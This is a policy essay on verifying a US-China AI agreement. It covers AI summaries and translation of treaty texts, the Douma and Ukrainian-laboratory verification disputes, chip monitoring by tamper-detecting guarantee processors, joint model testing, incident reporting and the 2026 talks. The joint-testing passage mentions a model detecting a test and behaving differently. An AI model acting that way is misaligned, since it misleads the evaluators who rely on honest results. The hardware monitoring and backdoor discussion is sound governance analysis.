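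Models and experts also miss different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models judged the strength of evidence in cancer research much as experts did. But together the models found only one of the four errors that a human had spotted in the presentation of results. They also found several that the human had missed, though two models reported errors that did not exist. This favours using AI alongside human reviewers.

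Omissions are harder to catch. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that when a model wrongly screens out a study, its evidence is missing from every later stage of the review. If a developer's censorship made a model skip research on, say, accidents at Chinese laboratories, readers of the summary would not see that anything was missing. The paper recommends open models for long-running reviews because a panel can run them locally and keep the same version. Open models would also let each government rerun the search and compare the results.

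AI translation could also create commitments that nobody accepted, because negotiators sometimes choose vague words on purpose and a model may make them more definite. For example, it might turn "humans should be involved" into "humans must decide". Translating the text back may not reveal the error, because the model could make the same mistake in both directions. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) makes a similar point about facts, noting that a model can give the same answer in two languages and be wrong in both. None of the studies above measured errors in translating diplomatic texts, so their error rates do not show how safe AI translation would be in treaty talks.

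### Two summaries of one incident report

In the imagined case where American AI agents break into a Chinese power grid, suppose both governments receive the same 200-page technical report. Washington has an American model summarise it, and Beijing uses a Chinese one. Each model must write its summary as numbered statements and cite the page that supports each one. A joint team then compares the statements and checks the report wherever they differ.

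Suppose the report contains 40 important facts and each model misstates four, including two that both misstate. Comparing the summaries exposes the four errors that appear in only one of them. On the two facts both models get wrong, Kim and colleagues' figure suggests they would give the same wrong version 60% of the time. On average, the team would therefore find 4.8 discrepancies and miss 1.2 errors, whereas a government that relied on one summary would miss four. The team might miss fewer, because the 60% comes from multiple-choice questions and models writing freely have more ways to differ.

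If both governments used the same model, they could get identical summaries with the same four errors. Different models are useful here because their disagreements show the team where to look for errors. To catch some of the errors the models share, the team could also check a random sample of the statements on which they agree. Checking 10 of the remaining 35 or so would give it about a 28% chance of finding any particular shared error.

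The comparison would also expose some censorship. If the Chinese model left out a passage about stolen party documents, or the American model left out the company's missing records, the omitted material would probably appear in the other model's summary. Each government could use the comparison without trusting the other's model, as long as it trusted that both models had received the same report and that its own experts could read the disputed pages.

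Some differences would remain after everyone had read those pages. The American summary might begin with the fact that nobody ordered the attack, and the Chinese one with the fact that the company ignored a warning. Both summaries could be accurate, and each government would choose which fact to put first based on whom it wanted to blame. The joint team could publish both facts without agreeing on their order.

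The process also cannot show whether the report is true. If the American company wrote it and omitted its most embarrassing records, the two summaries could match and both be misleading. Chinese officials would need access to the original records to find the omission.

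## Can inspection and agreed procedures replace shared belief?

Supporters of verification think that access to original records and sites offers a way around fragmentation. They argue that states can cooperate despite very different views of the world if they accept a procedure for settling the few facts on which a treaty depends. Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether AI threatens humanity as long as they agreed on how to find out, for example, how many chips are in a building.

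Seismic stations and satellites replaced shared belief for some nuclear limits, mostly where each side could monitor the other from a distance. This is harder for chemical and biological weapons, because governments have rejected inspectors' findings or refused to have inspectors at all.

### The Douma attack

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia denied it and accused the rebels of staging the attack. All these governments accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such attacks, so they disagreed only about what had happened.

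The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, announced a fact-finding mission within three days, but its inspectors did not reach the site until 21 April. By then the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian targets, relying on their own intelligence. The mission concluded in March 2019 that a chemical attack had taken place, but it had no mandate to assign blame, according to CNBC Africa's *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*.

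The mandate to assign blame was missing for political reasons. An earlier team, run jointly with the United Nations, had that mandate and had blamed Syria for several attacks, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to set up a new team that could assign blame. The OPCW (2023) announced the team's finding on Douma in January 2023, almost five years after the attack. The team had reasonable grounds to believe that at least one helicopter of Syria's elite Tiger Forces had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the investigators identified by name. According to Rudaw, they also examined and rejected Syria's claim that someone had brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere.

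During that time the inspectors themselves came under attack. In May 2019 an assessment by one OPCW inspector, who thought someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand, appeared on the website of a group of academics critical of Western policy in Syria. The OPCW's inquiry into the leak, *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), calls this person Inspector A. A second dissenter, known as Alex, also claimed to have evidence. According to Al-Bab (2019), his supporters treated his claims as fact on social media for several weeks before any of his documents appeared. A document that the United Nations (2020) circulated records a briefing at which a dissenting inspector said that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. At the same briefing, the head of a Russian foundation presented a rival investigation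 based on 15 witnesses.

The OPCW's inquiry heard from 29 witnesses, but the two dissenters declined to take part. It found that one had written a personal document using incomplete information. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reports that the other travelled to Damascus but never left the command post, because he had not completed the training required for Douma, and that he left the organisation before the team did most of its work. The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, told member states that the pair "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald.

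This inquiry into breaches of confidentiality gave reasons to trust the two men less, but it could not show that they were wrong about the cylinders. The later team's work on the staging theory is better evidence on that point. The OPCW might have suffered less from the leaks if it had first published the internal disagreement and its reasons for rejecting the minority view.

The team that blamed Syria for the Douma attack could not formally find it in breach, a power that belongs to the member states and the courts (OPCW, 2023). Members had already suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after the same team blamed Syria for other attacks. That vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed. In November 2023, ten months after the Douma finding, members voted 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, to recommend restrictions on exports that could help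 Syria make chemical weapons. Fewer members voted in favor the second time, despite the additional evidence, but the two votes were about different measures, and some governments may have believed the findings but disliked the remedy.

The procedure gave a detailed public account that most voting governments were willing to act on. It did not change Syria's or Russia's position, since both had strong reasons to deny the attack whatever the inspectors found. The OPCW has done much better with routine inspections. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, including those of the United States and Russia. Those governments had decided to give up the weapons and wanted others to know it.

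### Russia's claims about Ukrainian laboratories

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The US Defense Department had supported dozens of Ukrainian facilities through a programme originally created to secure leftover Soviet weapons materials. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories detected diseases and kept dangerous samples safe.

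The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating while exposing companies' secrets and the country's own research on defence against biological attack. AI companies could make the same objection.

Russia could therefore use only two procedures. It first called a consultative meeting of the convention's members, held in Geneva in August and September 2022. Russia presented documents and questions, and the United States and Ukraine replied. The members reached no consensus on whether the replies were adequate.

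Russia then complained to the UN Security Council and proposed a commission of inquiry made up of the Council's 15 members, including both the accuser and the accused. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and all ten elected members abstained. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

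Russia had offered little credible evidence, so the outcome was arguably good. But any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation, so a true accusation could have failed in the same way. The convention let governments debate the accusation but gave them no way to determine whether it was true.

Inspectors might not have ended the dispute either. Anthrax samples could serve vaccine research or a weapons programme, and an inspector who counts them still has to infer their purpose. Many AI systems are ambiguous in the same way. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them.

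### Which facts would an AI agreement need?

An AI agreement would therefore be easier to verify if it depended on things inspectors can count or measure rather than on a developer's intentions. Verifying it would probably require establishing up to four kinds of fact.

| Fact | How a rival could check it | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Registers of chips and data centres, site visits, satellite images | Hide a stock of unregistered chips |
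| Training runs | Records from the chips, or a rerun of selected parts | Tamper with the chips or falsify the records |
| Test results | Both sides run the same test on the same model | Submit a different model from the one in use |
| Incidents | A duty to report, backed by protected logs | Stay silent or define "incident" narrowly |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Its size in operations is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed used, and the time taken. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and working at 40% of full speed, would need about 290 days to reach that total. Inspectors who counted the chips every six months would know, without seeing any code, that nobody could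 have started and finished such a run there between visits.

With 100,000 chips, the same run would take 29 days, and counting the chips would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been used for.

### Monitoring the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the monitor into the hardware. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This "guarantee processor" could produce a checkable record of what the AI chip had done, or stop it from running computations that broke the rules.

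A government would suspect a monitor that its rival had designed. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia denied installing any. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that countries could design the monitor together and make each participant justify every design choice, so that a choice with a hidden purpose would stand out.

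If countries could not manage even that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, and countries outside both blocs could trust the device unless they expected the two blocs to collude. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%. The blocs would still need to protect the part that compares the two results, perhaps with nested enclosures from different makers.

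Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers, security cameras and detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in every 1,000. If a cheat slips *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that the testers pick at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

If inspectors test a random 0.1% of chips, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip when there are 1,000, and a 95% chance when there are 3,000. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would need many compromised chips, so it would run a serious risk of exposure. But a thief might need only one to copy a powerful model out of a protected data centre, and the chance of testing that chip is 0.1%. Random testing is therefore much better at enforcing a limit on large training runs than at preventing model theft. Aarne and Petrie combine it with other layers, including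 national intelligence agencies that would look for violations independently.

The scheme is still a proposal, and nobody has tried it between hostile states. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could expand a basic version fairly quickly and reach high confidence given enough time. Governments would also have to deal with the many powerful existing chips that lack a guarantee processor.

### Testing models together

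National AI institutes have tested models together, though only among friendly governments, and China does not belong to their international network. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, using Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. They found that small differences in method, and in how each institute hosted the model, could affect whether others reproduced its results.

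Suppose American and Chinese testers each write 200 questions to measure a dangerous ability, and the same model answers 62% of one set correctly and 55% of the other. Between rivals, that difference could look like cheating, but even if the two sets are equally hard, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The governments could avoid a quarrel by agreeing in advance on the number of questions, the test settings and the acceptable difference.

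For a closed model, they would also need to know that the company had submitted the version it actually used. The company could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could later recalculate it inside the company's data centre without taking a copy of the model. The fingerprint would identify the model but not show how it behaves. If the model can detect a test and behave differently during it, both teams could still get equally misleading results.

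### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents requires less access than inspection does. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to international health rules, which oblige governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and to the nuclear industry's standard scale for classifying accidents. Under the health rules, officials assess whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours, whether or not anyone else agrees with them on how many people will die.

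AI incidents could have a similar checklist. Officials might ask whether a system had entered computers without permission, whether it had crossed a border, whether its operator had been unable to stop it, and whether another government might mistake its actions for an attack. In the power grid case, officials could answer yes to all four questions within hours, long before anyone knew why the agents had done it.

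Mengesha also proposes a registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file advance plans for responding to given scenarios. They could do this even if they disagreed about how likely a disaster is, and the filings would create some common knowledge. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations often prefer to stay vague because it preserves their bargaining power. Rival states have a further reason to stay vague, because disclosing exactly what would make them retaliate shows an opponent how far it can safely go.

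A channel also works only if the other side answers. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. It argues that such talks can last if they stay narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have a long history, but Beijing cancelled them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings can help officials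 get to know one another, but they may stop when tension is highest.

### The American-Chinese talks in late 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they added the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of that agreement, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Their accounts of the unwritten understanding on military AI two months later differed much more. Agreed wording can evidently keep two governments' accounts similar even when their media are separate.

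It is less clear what the wording has produced. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the incident channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether it was working yet.

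On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". In September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He was also under pressure at home over a series of technology outages. His position has changed, but so far he has only stated an intention.

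Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through remote computing, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The leaders' next chance to add substance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

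Much will depend on the officials who serve under national leaders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions, an agreement between leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". This practical obstacle would remain even if Americans and Chinese agreed completely about the danger.

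### What rivals can afford to share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify several risks of cooperating on safety. Joint research might make AI more capable in general, or help the weaker side catch up. It might reveal military or commercial secrets. A participant might also plant a backdoor in software or equipment that both sides use.

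Safety and capability are hard to separate. Training on people's ratings, for example, can make a model both safer and more useful. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers are also sensitive because a good one may reveal what a government knows about making such weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be best suited to cooperation between rivals. Verification tools lose much of their value if only one side trusts them, so each country has a reason to let the other examine how they work. The paper considers only the risks of cooperating and does not try to measure how much each kind of cooperation would achieve.

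There are precedents for cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. The host could inspect the plane beforehand to check that it carried only approved sensors. This procedure did not depend on goodwill, but it could not stop the United States from leaving the treaty in 2020 or Russia from leaving in 2021.

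American and Chinese scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with researchers in China since 2017 than with those in any other foreign country, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

### Does agreement on the danger have to come first?

Critics of this approach argue that inspectors cannot start until governments decide what to inspect, and that this decision requires a shared view of what is dangerous. The chemical weapons inspectors in Douma at least had a clear rule to apply, but AI has no equivalent. Brookings recommends that American and Chinese technical experts first exchange information regularly, and that the two governments consider red lines only after rebuilding a minimum of trust. On this view, verification comes late and cannot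 replace the earlier steps.

Governments can accept the same limit for different reasons. Washington might accept a cap on the size of training runs because it fears losing control of the resulting model. Beijing might accept the same cap because the United States has more advanced chips and would reach it first. Inspectors would count the same computing operations either way. Tsinghua CISS suggests starting with efforts to prevent misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which it considers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Neither government wants such groups to have a biological weapon, whatever it thinks of the other's intentions.

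The two governments may disagree when the limit has to change. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after two years a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would allow abilities that once required four times as many. To hold ability steady, the governments would have to lower the cap to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Given their different reasons for the cap, Washington would favour lowering it, but Beijing might not if the lower figure began to restrict Chinese companies as well.

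Aarne and Petrie consider rules that expire unless the parties renew them, after which a baseline set of rules applies. The baseline would determine who benefits from a deadlock. If it had no cap on model size, a government that wanted to race could get its way by refusing to agree. If it had a strict cap, the more cautious government could refuse to agree, and the other would have to offer something in return for permission to build larger models.
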